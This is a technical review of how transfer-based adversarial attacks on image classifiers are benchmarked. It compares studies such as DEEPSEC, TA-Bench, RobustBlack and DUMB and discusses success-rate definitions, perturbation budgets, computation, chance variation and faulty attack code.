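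### All the pictures, or only those that fooled the source

In DEEPSEC, Ling and colleagues tested defended networks only with adversarial examples that had already fooled the undefended source. Carlini uses two of the attacks to explain why the resulting rates are not comparable. LLC takes one step towards the class that the source considers least likely, and ILLC takes many small steps towards it. Against a network defended by adversarial training, DEEPSEC gives LLC a success rate of 39% and ILLC one of 16.3%, so LLC looks more than twice as good. But LLC had fooled the source on only 134 of 1,000 pictures, and ILLC on all 1,000:

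| Attack | Pictures attacked | Fooled the source | Of those, fooled the defended network | Rate among source-fooling pictures | Rate among all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 1,000 | 134 | about 52 | 39% | 5.2% |
| ILLC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 163 | 16.3% | 16.3% |

Over all 1,000 pictures, the order reverses and ILLC has the higher rate. But LLC's 5.2% counts its 866 untested pictures as failures. Some of them might have fooled the defended network, if only because it misclassifies some clean pictures. LLC would match ILLC if 111 of the 866 (13%) did.

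The first rate can still be useful to an attacker who has plenty of pictures, tries each one on the source and sends only those that work, because it estimates what fraction of the pictures sent will succeed. The second rate is more useful to someone who needs to get one particular picture past a filter. The first rate also favours weak attacks, because the few pictures on which a weak attack fools the source are probably the easiest.

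Most later benchmarks calculate the transfer rate over all images, including those that failed to fool the source model. In Wang and colleagues' results, the one-step FGSM fooled its ResNet-50 source on 49.2% of images and the vision transformer on 11.9%. I-FGSM fooled the source on 99.6% and the transformer on 7.5%. Counting only the images that fooled the source would leave I-FGSM's transfer rate at about 7.5% and could raise FGSM's to as much as 24%. FGSM would probably still rank higher, but its lead could more than triple.

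Some victims are hard to fool even with full access, and a low transfer rate may reflect only that. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore also report a normalised rate:

Normalised transfer rate = transfer rate to the victim / success rate of the same attack made directly on the victim

In one test, PGD examples made on an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B fooled an adversarially trained Swin-B on 5.0% of pictures, and examples made on Swin-B fooled ConvNeXt-B on 2.2%. Direct attacks succeeded on 32.4% of pictures for Swin-B and 14.2% for ConvNeXt-B. Dividing each transfer rate by the direct rate for the same target gives normalised rates of 15.4% and 15.5%, so the raw transfer rates differ only because ConvNeXt-B is harder to attack in general.

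Normalising can make an attack look more transferable if it does badly when made directly on the victim. PGD transferred from the same ConvNeXt-B source to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 6.8% of pictures, and OPS, an attack that combines many input transformations, on 8.8%. When made directly on the ResNet-50, PGD succeeded on 32.2% and OPS on only 13.4%. Dividing the transfer rates by these direct rates gives 21% for PGD and 66% for OPS, although their transfer rates differ by just two percentage points.

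### Pictures the victim already got wrong

Zhao and colleagues tested the 23 transfer attacks and the PGD baseline from their visibility comparison against undefended networks and 11 defences. They kept 5,000 ImageNet pictures that four convolutional networks all classified correctly, and counted a success whenever a victim's answer on the altered picture was wrong. These are some of the success rates from a ResNet-50 source. The last column is for an adversarially trained network, and the top row gives each victim's error rate without any attack:

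| Attack | DenseNet121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.3% | 22.2% |
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| MI | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 22.6% |
| DI | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 22.9% |
| FIA | 97.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% | 25.1% |
| GAPF | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 72.5% | 23.4% |
| CDA | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 26.0% |
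| RFA (one of two variants) | 77.7% | 68.7% | 81.1% | 73.3% | 62.0% |

The adversarially trained network misclassifies 22.1% of pictures under PGD and 22.2% with no attack. Only RFA clearly affects it. RFA does worse than PGD on DenseNet121 and VGG-19, so the best attack depends heavily on the victim model. PGD's 21.2% success rate on ViT could also include up to 5.3 percentage points from pictures that ViT misclassifies without an attack.

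Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained victim model probably has a similar floor. Except for OPS, which scores 60.9%, the gradient-based and input-transformation attacks in their benchmark all score between 39.7% and 50.5% on this model, while the same attacks range from 7.5% to 68.4% on ViT.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts an attack as successful when it changes the victim's prediction. This excludes mistakes the victim already makes on clean pictures if the attack leaves them unchanged, but it includes pictures that move from one wrong class to another, or from a wrong class to the right one. By this measure, MI-FGSM succeeded on 1.68% of pictures against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 22.6% in the table above. *RobustBlack* also used a smaller budget, 4/255, but most of the gap is probably due to the victim's mistakes on clean pictures.

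Another solution is to keep only the pictures that every model in the study classifies correctly. Li and colleagues do this in TA-Bench with 5,000 pictures and ten models, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues with 500 pictures. Any error after the attack must then come from the attack or from preprocessing. But pictures that ten networks all classify correctly are probably easy, so the transfer rates may be lower than for ordinary pictures. Each additional model can also shrink the set. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues report the victims' accuracy on the altered pictures instead of a success rate, which makes it easier to add victims later.

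### How much the attacker may change

Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran the same attacks with different budgets and goals. The source was a standard ResNet-50, and the rates are averages over three standard victim models: ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| P2FA (disrupts internal features) | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
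| MEF (searches for a flat region of high loss) | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| AWT (adapts the source model) | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| BFA (disrupts internal features) | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS (combined transformations) | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

OPS ranks first at every budget, but its success rate falls by four fifths when the budget drops from 16/255 to 4/255. With the same change, BFA falls from second to fourth and MEF rises from fourth to second. At the smaller budget, every attack still fools the source model on at least 94% of images, so the lower success rates come from weaker transfer.

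The targeted results are harder to interpret because both attacks mostly failed on the source model. AWT reached its target class there for only 13.6% of pictures, and BFA for 27.0%. Their near-zero transfer rates could therefore reflect poor transfer or this initial failure.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a budget of 16/255 exaggerates transferability, because a perturbation that large may damage the image enough to fool many networks that share no weakness. As evidence, they point out that replacing the standard ResNet-50 source with an adversarially trained Swin-B raised plain PGD's average transfer rate to standard victims from 6.2% to 78.5%. This shows that transfer depends heavily on the source, but it isn't strong evidence that image damage explains the high rates, because the budget was the same in both cases. The robust source may have led PGD to alter coarser features that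 all the victims use. Random noise of the same size would be a more direct control. If it left the victims' accuracy intact, damage alone couldn't explain the high rates.

### How much computation each attack gets

An attack that computes 20 gradients per step uses 20 times as much computation as one that computes a single gradient. DI's designers used one randomly resized and padded copy of the picture per step, while the later attack VT usually averages gradients over 20 nearby points. Zhao and colleagues made examples on Inception-v3 and tested them on ResNet-50:

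| Attack | Copies per step | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

VT looks about three percentage points better than DI, an older attack, when VT uses 20 input copies and DI uses one, but DI is almost eight points better when both use 20. More copies helped all five input-augmentation attacks that Zhao and colleagues compared. The two oldest, DI and TI, did best whenever the attacks used the same number of copies, while Admix, the newest, did badly.

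Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the variety of its copies, which they measure by how far the transformation moves the logit of the predicted class. DI scores 0.23, TI 0.0017 and VT 0.000091. The methods rank in the same order by transferability, but TI transfers nearly as well as DI with less than a hundredth of its score, so this measure can't fully explain the differences.

TA-Bench ran a similar test, comparing VT and two other attacks, IR and TAIG, with simple baselines that used the same kinds of random change and the same number of gradient computations. The baselines did better in all three cases. The benefit of these attacks may therefore come mostly from averaging many gradients, and less from the ideas their designers emphasised.

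Unequal computation also affects newer comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, VMI-FGSM, which includes VT's averaging, has a mean success rate of 52.7%, ahead of 49.6% for DIM, the version of DI with momentum. DEM, which applies DIM's transformation to several copies with different resizing factors, reaches 68.1%. Wang and colleagues warn that many papers compare new attacks with weak or unsuitable baselines. They note that several gradient-based attacks published after VMI-FGSM do worse, including AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%).

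The number of steps also affects the comparison. According to Zhao and colleagues, momentum attacks such as MI reach their best transfer rate within about 10 steps and may then get worse as they over-fit to the source model. Other kinds of attack keep improving for longer, so a comparison at 10 steps, the setting Wang and colleagues use for untargeted attacks, may favour momentum attacks. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the transfer rate against the number of steps to show whether an attack had finished improving or had passed its peak.

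The same attack name can refer to different methods in different studies. Wang and colleagues implement TI by blurring the gradient to imitate shifting the image, and this version has the lowest mean success rate of all the input-transformation attacks in their benchmark. Li and colleagues shift the image itself because they found that this works better. "PI-FGSM" is a momentum attack in TA-Bench and an unrelated patch-based attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

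### Testing an idea on its own or with others

TA-Bench covers more than 30 attacks, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps for the iterated ones. Li and colleagues first searched for the best combination of input changes and momentum. The winner adds random noise, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and pads the picture, shifts it, and uses the momentum version of PI-FGSM. They then added other researchers' methods to this combination and, separately, to plain I-FGSM. With a ResNet-50 source, the average accuracy of the nine victims was as follows, and a lower figure means a stronger attack:

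| Method added | To plain I-FGSM | To the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| FIA (disrupts important features) | 68.48% | 38.22% |
| NAA (also disrupts important features) | 70.34% | 38.04% |
| SGM (favours gradients through skip connections) | 72.56% | 31.97% |
| RFA (adversarially trained source) | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| LGV (series of retrained sources) | 74.84% | 31.82% |
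| MoreBayesian (source with random weights) | 63.40% | 27.09% |

Every method in the table improves plain I-FGSM, and RFA improves it most. But adding FIA, NAA or RFA to the best combination makes it worse, and RFA ranks last there. Testing RFA only with plain I-FGSM would therefore miss that attackers could get better results from the best combination without RFA.

Combining more techniques doesn't always make an attack transfer better. Averaged over all ten sources, the best combination left the victims with an accuracy of 42.42%. Adding SI, which rescales pixel values, weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 43.12%, and adding Admix, which mixes in other pictures, raised it to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suspect that the combined changes push the picture too far from anything the source has learned to recognise. They used default settings throughout the search, so careful tuning might change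 these results.

Li and colleagues did tune the settings for the methods added afterwards. They used 500 separate pictures but the same ten models that later served as victims, which gives the attacker information that a real attacker wouldn't have. To check whether this affected the results, they also tested the attacks on 15 other victim models. The conclusions stayed the same, except that a different attack, LinBP on a ConvNeXt source, came first.

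### Which sources and victims, and how to average them

Each of the ten models in TA-Bench serves in turn as the source, with the other nine as victims. For a source s, the average accuracy is

AA(s) = (1/9) · Σ_{v ≠ s} [accuracy of victim v on the pictures made on s]

Li and colleagues then summarise an attack with three numbers:

- The average AA (AAA) is the mean of AA(s) over all ten sources.
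- The best AA (BAA) is the lowest AA(s), from the source that suits the attacker best.
- The worst AA (WAA) is the highest AA(s), from the source that suits the attacker least.

The best combination on its own has an AAA of 42.42%, a BAA of 32.74% with ViT-B as the source, and a WAA of 58.62% with Inception-v3. Changing only the source therefore changes the victims' accuracy by about 26 percentage points. The BAA is useful to an attacker who can find out which source works best, while the WAA is more useful to a defender who wants to know whether an attack depends on a lucky choice of source.

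Which attack does better can also depend on the source model. With plain I-FGSM, FIA does better than NAA from ResNet-50 and VGG-19, but NAA does better from each of the other eight sources. Many earlier papers used only older convolutional networks, so they could easily have found FIA superior.

The choice of victim models also changes which source looks better. Li and colleagues ran SGM with the best combination on two source models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 2.72% on VGG-19 and 7.92% on Inception-v3, while those made on ViT-B reduced it to 28.32% and 36.40%. ResNet-50 is clearly the better source for attacking older networks like these. Over all nine victims, however, ViT-B is slightly better, with an accuracy of 28.80% against 31.97% for ResNet-50, because ResNet-50's examples do poorly on transformers other than ViT-B.

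The choice of victims probably also explains a disagreement about generator-based attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' results, GAPF fools the three undefended convolutional victims more than 99% of the time. In TA-Bench, GAPF leaves ten victims with an average accuracy of 52.91%, compared with 31.14% for the best combination from the same ResNet-152 source. The two are close on the older convolutional networks. VGG-19, for instance, has an accuracy of 6.20% under GAPF and 7.14% under the combination, while ViT-B has 85.76% and 49.48%. Zhao and colleagues also used twice the budget and tested each attack with only its core technique, so they compared GAPF with weaker attacks.

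An attack that works on only some sources should be compared with other attacks on those sources alone. PNA changes how gradients pass through a transformer's attention layers, so Li and colleagues ran it only on four transformers. Added to the best combination, it gives a WAA of 31.50%, the lowest of all. Without PNA, the combination has a WAA of 58.62% across all sources, but these include Inception-v3, its worst source, which is not one of the four transformers. On those four, its WAA without PNA is 45.24%, so PNA lowers the WAA by about 14 percentage points, not the 27 suggested by the figure for all sources.

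Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred attacks and ran them by category under one set of conditions, mostly from a ResNet-50 source. For gradient-based attacks, their average covers 13 models, and ResNet-50 is one of them. This rewards attacks for fooling their own source:

| Attack | Average with the source | Average without the source |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% |
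| I-FGS²M (gives larger gradient entries larger steps) | 31.4% | 25.7% |

I-FGS²M ranks above FGSM in the published average but falls below it when the source model is excluded. The top of the ranking hardly changes, because the best attacks all fool the source nearly every time. The remaining 12 models still mix undefended networks with defences, including the adversarially trained victim with its floor of about 40%, so their average doesn't describe any one situation an attacker would face.

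Results from different studies are hard to combine even when the conditions look the same. Wang and colleagues used the same image dataset, attack library and budget as Wang, Zheng and colleagues, and both groups used a standard ResNet-50 as the source. Against a Swin transformer, MEF succeeded on 88.3% of images and BFA on 82.3% in the first study, compared with 43.8% and 52.2% in the second. The two groups selected different images and may have used different versions of the networks, which was enough to halve MEF's success rate and put BFA ahead.

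### Chance variation

Few comparisons report how much an attack's success rate varies between repeated runs. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's implementation of FGSM 16 times on handwritten digits and got an average success rate of 32.7% on the source model, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If two equally good attacks both varied this much, single runs would typically differ by nearly 10 points. Carlini concludes that many of DEEPSEC's pairwise comparisons would not be statistically significant.

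The number of pictures also limits how precisely a study can measure transfer rates. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 pictures, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.7 with 5,000. Comparisons are somewhat more precise when both attacks are tested on the same pictures. DI's lead of almost eight points over VT, measured on 5,000 pictures, is far too large to be due to chance, but a lead of one point on 1,000 pictures could easily be due to chance.

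Djilani and colleagues report standard deviations. LGV had a success rate of 90.11% against an undefended ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 0.12. For MI-FGSM against several defended networks, the standard deviation was 0.00, probably because the attack involves no random choices. These figures measure only the variation caused by randomness in the attack. A new set of pictures or a retrained source model could change the rate by much more.

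### When the attacker's data and model don't match the victim's

In most benchmarks, the source and the victim learned from the same training pictures. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, varied three things that a real attacker may not know: where the victim's training data came from, which architecture it uses, and how its training data is divided between the classes. Each can match or differ, which gives eight cases:

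| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class balance | Victims for each source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same | 1 |
| C2 | same | same | different | 3 |
| C3 | same | different | same | 2 |
| C4 | same | different | different | 6 |
| C5 | different | same | same | 1 |
| C6 | different | same | different | 3 |
| C7 | different | different | same | 2 |
| C8 | different | different | different | 6 |

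They collected pictures from Bing and Google for three two-class tasks: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task they trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on each data source, with one class making up 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the training pictures. This gave 24 models per task and 72 in all. In C1, attacks are tested only on the model used to create them, so the success rate isn't a transfer rate.

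Architecture made the largest difference. Attacks worked much better in C1, C2, C5 and C6, where the architectures match, and nearly failed in the other four cases. TI-FGSM, the only attack tested that was designed for transfer, usually did best. In telling men from women, it came close to 100% in four of the eight cases. The models were also least accurate on that task, which may have made them easier to fool.

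Class balance affected how well attacks worked in each direction, which a single average would hide. On the men-and-women task, for example, when men made up only 20% of the training pictures, TI-FGSM could easily get pictures of men classified as women but had great difficulty doing the reverse. A network trained mostly on pictures of women probably tends to classify unclear pictures as women, so some of these successes may have little to do with weaknesses that the source and victim networks share.

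Alecci and colleagues also tried changes that need no source model, such as blurring the image, inverting its colours or covering part of it with a black square. Across the three tasks, these changes beat the gradient-based attacks in 79, 81 and 101 of 336 comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed. An attacker who knows little about the victim model might therefore do as well with simple edits like these, at least if the change doesn't have to be subtle.

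The DUMB results are weak evidence of how often subtle attacks transfer. Alecci and colleagues chose each attack's strength to maximise success on the source model while keeping the average SSIM at 0.4 or above, and allowed L∞ changes of up to 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps. With only two classes, any error is also a targeted success, so the rates aren't comparable with those on ImageNet.

A matching architecture doesn't guarantee transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained, using PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Examples made on the standard network fooled the robust one on 0.4% of pictures, and those made on the robust network fooled the standard one on 5.6%. In the DUMB tests, the models were trained on different data, but all had standard training, which may be why matching the architecture helped so much.

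### Defended victims

RobustBlack tests attacks against defended networks from RobustBench, using 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The LGV attack, with a standard WideResNet-50-2 as its source, changed the prediction of an undefended ResNet-50 on 90.11% of images but that of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 2.92%. The rate was 1.03% on Swin-L, a much larger network with stronger adversarial training. Attacks that do very well against undefended networks may therefore be almost useless against a defended one, at least when the attacker uses a standard source network.

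Switching to an adversarially trained source improved attacks on robust victims by an average of 6.42 percentage points but weakened attacks on the undefended ResNet-50 by an average of 35.19 points. This agrees with Fenaux and colleagues' finding that defended sources work well for attacking defended victims.

Some of the success rates in RobustBlack don't measure transfer, because four of the attacks in the first experiment query the victim model and adjust the image according to its outputs. One of them, Square, needs no source model, and it was the most successful attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, at 16.05%. This result shows that the network is easier to fool when the attacker can query it, but it doesn't measure how well any adversarial example transfers.

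RobustBlack also shows how hard it is to compare models using such low success rates. Of 5,000 pictures, MI-FGSM succeeded on 1.28% against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and 1.34% against a larger WideResNet-50-2, a difference of three pictures.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues report a far higher rate for another kind of defended victim, a classifier behind a diffusion purifier. With a budget of 4/255, examples made through one purifier succeeded against eight others on an average of 80.4% of pictures. However, the researchers deliberately used the same standard ResNet-50 behind every purifier to isolate the purifier's effect, so the attacker had full access to the classifier. The 80.4% is therefore not comparable with the 14.3% that OPS achieved between different classifiers at the same budget, and an attacker who didn't know the classifier would probably do worse.

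### Commercial services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer attacks on image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. The attacker knows neither the victim model's architecture nor its training data. For each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying gender, they altered 200 pictures under 180 combinations of source model, training method and attack, producing 36,000 adversarial examples per task.

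Measuring success is harder here because the services don't use ImageNet's classes and usually return several labels at once. A picture of a baseball might come back as "sports", "sphere" and "baseball", each with its own confidence. Mao and colleagues looked at each service's answers to unaltered pictures and listed by hand the labels that fit each class. They ignored labels below a confidence of 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, since the last two tend to give lower scores. They then computed two rates over all the pictures sent:

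- The misclassification rate is the share of pictures for which no label fitting the true class remains.
- The matching rate is the share for which a label appears that fits the wrong class chosen by the source.

Averaged over the settings with ResNet sources, the results for objects were:

| Service | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
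| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Alibaba's matching rate is higher than its misclassification rate, which would be impossible for a classifier that returns only one label. A service that returns several labels can add the wrong one without dropping the right one. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to get a banned picture past a filter needs the right label to disappear, while one trying to get an innocent picture flagged only needs the wrong label to appear.

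Mao and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank the services. The results depend on the ten object classes, the hand-made label lists and the confidence thresholds, and a higher threshold makes the right label more likely to drop out. The reported standard errors of about 0.4 percentage points also make the averages look more precise than they are, because they only measure variation between settings. Every setting used the same 200 pictures, and a new set could shift a rate of 23% by several points.

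The study is better suited to comparing attacks, because it tested each one on the same services and pictures. Compared with a universal perturbation, FGSM's misclassification rate was 7.3 percentage points higher, PGD's was 0.3 points higher, and the Carlini-Wagner attack's was 4.7 points lower. Mao and colleagues conclude that single-step attacks transfer better than iterated ones. FGSM also transferred better than I-FGSM in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. But FGSM's perturbations are usually larger than PGD's and much larger than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Mao and colleagues also found that transfer depends much more on a perturbation's L₂ size than on its L∞ size, so at least part of FGSM's advantage may come from its larger perturbations.

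Zhao and colleagues also tested Google's service and found much higher rates, 55% for plain PGD and 94% for GAPF. They used different images, newer attacks and their own way of matching labels. The service may also have changed between the two studies, and outside researchers cannot test the older version.

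## Sixteen attacks scored on all three properties: the DEEPSEC study and its critics

Unlike most transfer benchmarks, DEEPSEC checks whether the same adversarial examples survive blur or compression. Ling and colleagues ran 16 attacks on the same pictures and scored each one on misclassification, visibility, survival and transfer. They presented the results at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where Carlini presented a poster calling the results "fundamentally flawed and misleading". Most of his objections concern how DEEPSEC tests defences, but several also affect the attack scores.

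### How the study worked

DEEPSEC uses two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, Ling and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network with 20 layers, and chose 1,000 pictures that it classified correctly. Each attack altered these pictures using the ResNet-20 as its source model.

Ling and colleagues evaluated saved copies of the altered pictures, so the survival and transfer scores describe the same attack with the same settings. Scores from separate papers might describe one attack at two different budgets.

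The 16 attacks include single-step methods such as FGSM, iterative ones such as BIM and PGD, and attacks that look for a small change, such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They also include JSMA, which alters only a few pixels, chosen for how strongly they affect the target class.

To measure transfer, Ling and colleagues tested the altered pictures on three other networks. One had the same design as the source network but was trained separately, another had a slightly different design, and the third had a completely different one. The transfer scores below are averages over these three networks.

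For the compression test, the platform uses Guetzli, a JPEG encoder that uses a model of human vision to decide which details to discard. At 90% quality, Guetzli may therefore discard different details than an ordinary encoder would at the same setting, so the attacks' survival rates do not exactly predict results with other JPEG software.

### DeepFool, OptMargin and FGSM

Three of the attacks show the main contrasts. These are their scores on CIFAR-10:

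| Attack | Misclassification rate | Survival under blur | Survival under compression | Mean transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 100% | 6.4% | 22.6% | 11.8% |
| OptMargin | 100% | 92.9% | 90.8% | 20.9% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 89.7% | 94.2% | 93.2% | 89.7% |

DeepFool and OptMargin both fool the source model on every image, but mild blur undoes nearly all of DeepFool's examples and very few of OptMargin's. This is consistent with their designs, since DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary and OptMargin leaves a margin beyond it.

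That margin helps much less with transfer. OptMargin's survival rate is about 14 times DeepFool's under blur and four times under compression, but its transfer rate is less than twice as high. OptMargin checks the margin only on the source model, which gives no direct information about where another network's boundaries lie, so a picture deep inside the source's region for "cat" can still be in another network's region for "dog".

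DeepFool's 11.8% and OptMargin's 20.9% may include pictures that the victim models would have misclassified even unaltered, because Ling and colleagues chose the pictures based on the source model's classifications, not the victims'. If the victims misclassified 8% of the unaltered pictures, DeepFool could have added as little as about 4 percentage points and OptMargin about 13. OptMargin would then transfer about three times as well as DeepFool, although both would still transfer poorly.

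OptMargin survives blur and compression about as well as FGSM but transfers less than a quarter as well, so an attack can survive mild preprocessing and still transfer badly. None of the 16 attacks transfers well but fails under blur. This may be partly because a blur with a radius of 0.5 changes the source network's behaviour less than replacing that network with another does. An example that works on several other networks would then usually still work when slightly blurred.

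FGSM has a slightly higher survival rate than OptMargin under blur, but it fooled the source model on only 89.7% of the pictures before blurring. About 84% of all FGSM's pictures still fool the source model after blurring, compared with 93% of OptMargin's. OptMargin is therefore the better choice for an attacker who can run the source model and expects only mild blur.

It is unclear whether FGSM's 89.7% transfer rate is a share of all 1,000 pictures or only of the 897 that fooled the source model. FGSM fools an average victim model on 897 pictures in the first case and about 805 in the second, both far more than OptMargin's 209.

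FGSM transfers better than DeepFool and OptMargin, but it also makes large perturbations. At ε = 0.1, it changes nearly every value by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the L₂ size of the change can reach 0.1 · √3,072, or about 5.5. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and OptMargin adds only as much as it needs to keep its margin. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of FGSM's method from that of its perturbation size. Comparing all three attacks at the same L₂ size would be fairer.

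PGD scores high on all four measures, again with a perturbation budget large enough to be visible. This result shows that one attack can fool the source model, still work after blur and compression, and transfer to other models, but it doesn't show that the attack can do all this without a person noticing.

### Raising the confidence of one attack

Comparing different attacks changes several things at once. A cleaner test is to change one setting of a single attack, and the Carlini-Wagner attack has a suitable one in κ, the lead in logits that the search tries to give the wrong class. Ling and colleagues raised κ from 0 to 20 and obtained these results:

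| Measure | κ = 0 | κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in the wrong class | 0.393 | 1.000 |
| Survival under blur | 0.9% | 73.6% |
| Survival under compression | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Mean transfer rate | 1.6% | 6.5% |

The two confidence figures roughly match what the attack's formula predicts. With κ = 0, the top two classes are nearly tied, so neither can be much above 0.5. With κ = 20, the wrong class is e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as probable as the runner-up, so its confidence rounds to 1.000.

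Raising κ from 0 to 20 makes far more examples survive blur, but more than 95% of the high-confidence examples still fail after compression. This is a serious problem for noise tolerance, which DEEPSEC measures as the gap between the top two probabilities. That gap must be close to 0 at κ = 0 and close to 1 at κ = 20, so the score goes from almost the worst possible to almost the best. This fits the large improvement under blur but not the results under compression. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's experiments with photographed prints had already given reason to doubt that high-confidence examples are durable.

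The difference between blur and compression may come from how each reduces a perturbation. A mild blur shrinks every component by a fixed fraction, while JPEG rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step. If the step for one fine pattern is 20 and the coefficient in the original picture is 0, an attack that raises the coefficient to 4 has no effect after compression, because 4 rounds to 0. Doubling the change to 8 has no effect either, since 8 also rounds to 0. A blur that keeps 57% of the pattern would leave 2.3 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. Raising κ probably enlarges many small changes enough to survive the blur but leaves most of them below the rounding threshold.

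This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepFool also makes small changes and 22.6% of its examples survive compression. Part of the gap may arise because DeepFool is untargeted and the Carlini-Wagner attack is targeted, so only the latter fails if compression pushes a picture into a third class. For the same reason, their transfer rates, 11.8% for DeepFool and 1.6% for Carlini-Wagner, may reflect tasks of unequal difficulty.

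OptMargin's 90.8% under compression suggests another cause. Raising κ makes the source more certain at the exact point x', while OptMargin makes the source wrong at a set of points around x'. Rounding errors from compression move the picture in a direction the attacker didn't choose, which is closer to the disturbance OptMargin is designed to survive. A perturbation that depends on many finely adjusted changes could produce very high confidence at x' but lose it a short distance away.

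Transfer rises fourfold, from 1.6% to 6.5%, but the attack still fails on more than nine pictures in ten. Carlini and Wagner proposed raising κ to improve transfer, and it does help here. Source confidence achieves little by itself, though, at least up to κ = 20 on these networks. A larger κ might transfer better, but it would make the perturbation more visible.

### Faulty attack code

The most damaging part of Carlini's critique concerns the implementations. He compared DEEPSEC's scores on MNIST with his own reimplementation, with an existing library of attacks called CleverHans and with earlier papers:

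| Attack | DEEPSEC's misclassification rate | Rate from other implementations |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% |
| JSMA, γ = 0.1 | 76% | 95% |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% |

For JSMA, γ is the share of the picture that the attack may change. A low success rate could mean that DEEPSEC's networks were unusually hard to fool. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini describes a check that rules this out for FGSM. He copied the weights of DEEPSEC's trained network into a version that CleverHans could use and confirmed that both versions gave the same predictions with the same confidence on every training and test picture. He then ran CleverHans's FGSM on the copy and gave the resulting pictures to the original network. It misclassified 61% of them, so the fault had to lie in DEEPSEC's FGSM attack.

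These figures are all from MNIST, while the scores for DeepFool, OptMargin, FGSM and κ above are from CIFAR-10. FGSM's misclassification rate was 30.4% on MNIST but 89.7% on CIFAR-10, so a similar fault could have lowered the CIFAR-10 rate by at most about 10 points. But a corrected attack would produce different perturbations, which could raise or lower its survival and transfer rates.

Carlini examined four attacks and one defence, and found at least one significant flaw in each. He did not examine DeepFool, OptMargin or the Carlini-Wagner attack, and given those findings, they may also be flawed. It is somewhat reassuring that the DeepFool and OptMargin scores fit what the attacks were designed to do. The 4.9% compression survival at κ = 20 is harder to explain and is the first figure worth reproducing with independent code.

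The draft also lists settings that differ between the paper and the code. For R+FGSM, which takes a random step before the gradient step, the paper gives ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, while the project's instructions give ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5. The two may describe the same attack if α in the instructions is the fraction of ε that goes to the random step. The paper also omits how many iterations the gradient-based attacks used. This matters more for transfer because some iterated attacks transfer worse after too many iterations.

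Carlini notes in the draft that DEEPSEC's Carlini-Wagner attack uses 5 rounds of search for the constant c, while the original code uses 10, but expects this to have little effect on accuracy. Fewer rounds could leave some perturbations larger than necessary, which might slightly help them survive preprocessing. This can't easily explain the gap between blur and compression, since both tests used the same attack.

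As of August 2024, Ling and colleagues had last changed the public code on 21 May 2019, four days after Carlini posted his critique. The project page mentions a rewrite for "better readability and adaptability" but lists no revised scores. Carlini advises against using the platform to evaluate defences until someone confirms that the remaining attacks and defences are correct.

### Missing error bars

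Carlini objects that DEEPSEC gives no measure of variation. In his repeated runs of FGSM on MNIST, the standard deviation was 6.8 points. That is surprisingly large, because FGSM makes no random choices and so should give the same result every time on a fixed network and fixed pictures. Even if each run used a new random set of 1,000 pictures, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. The extra variation may be another sign of faulty code. One possible cause is a network left in training mode, where some kinds of layer behave randomly.

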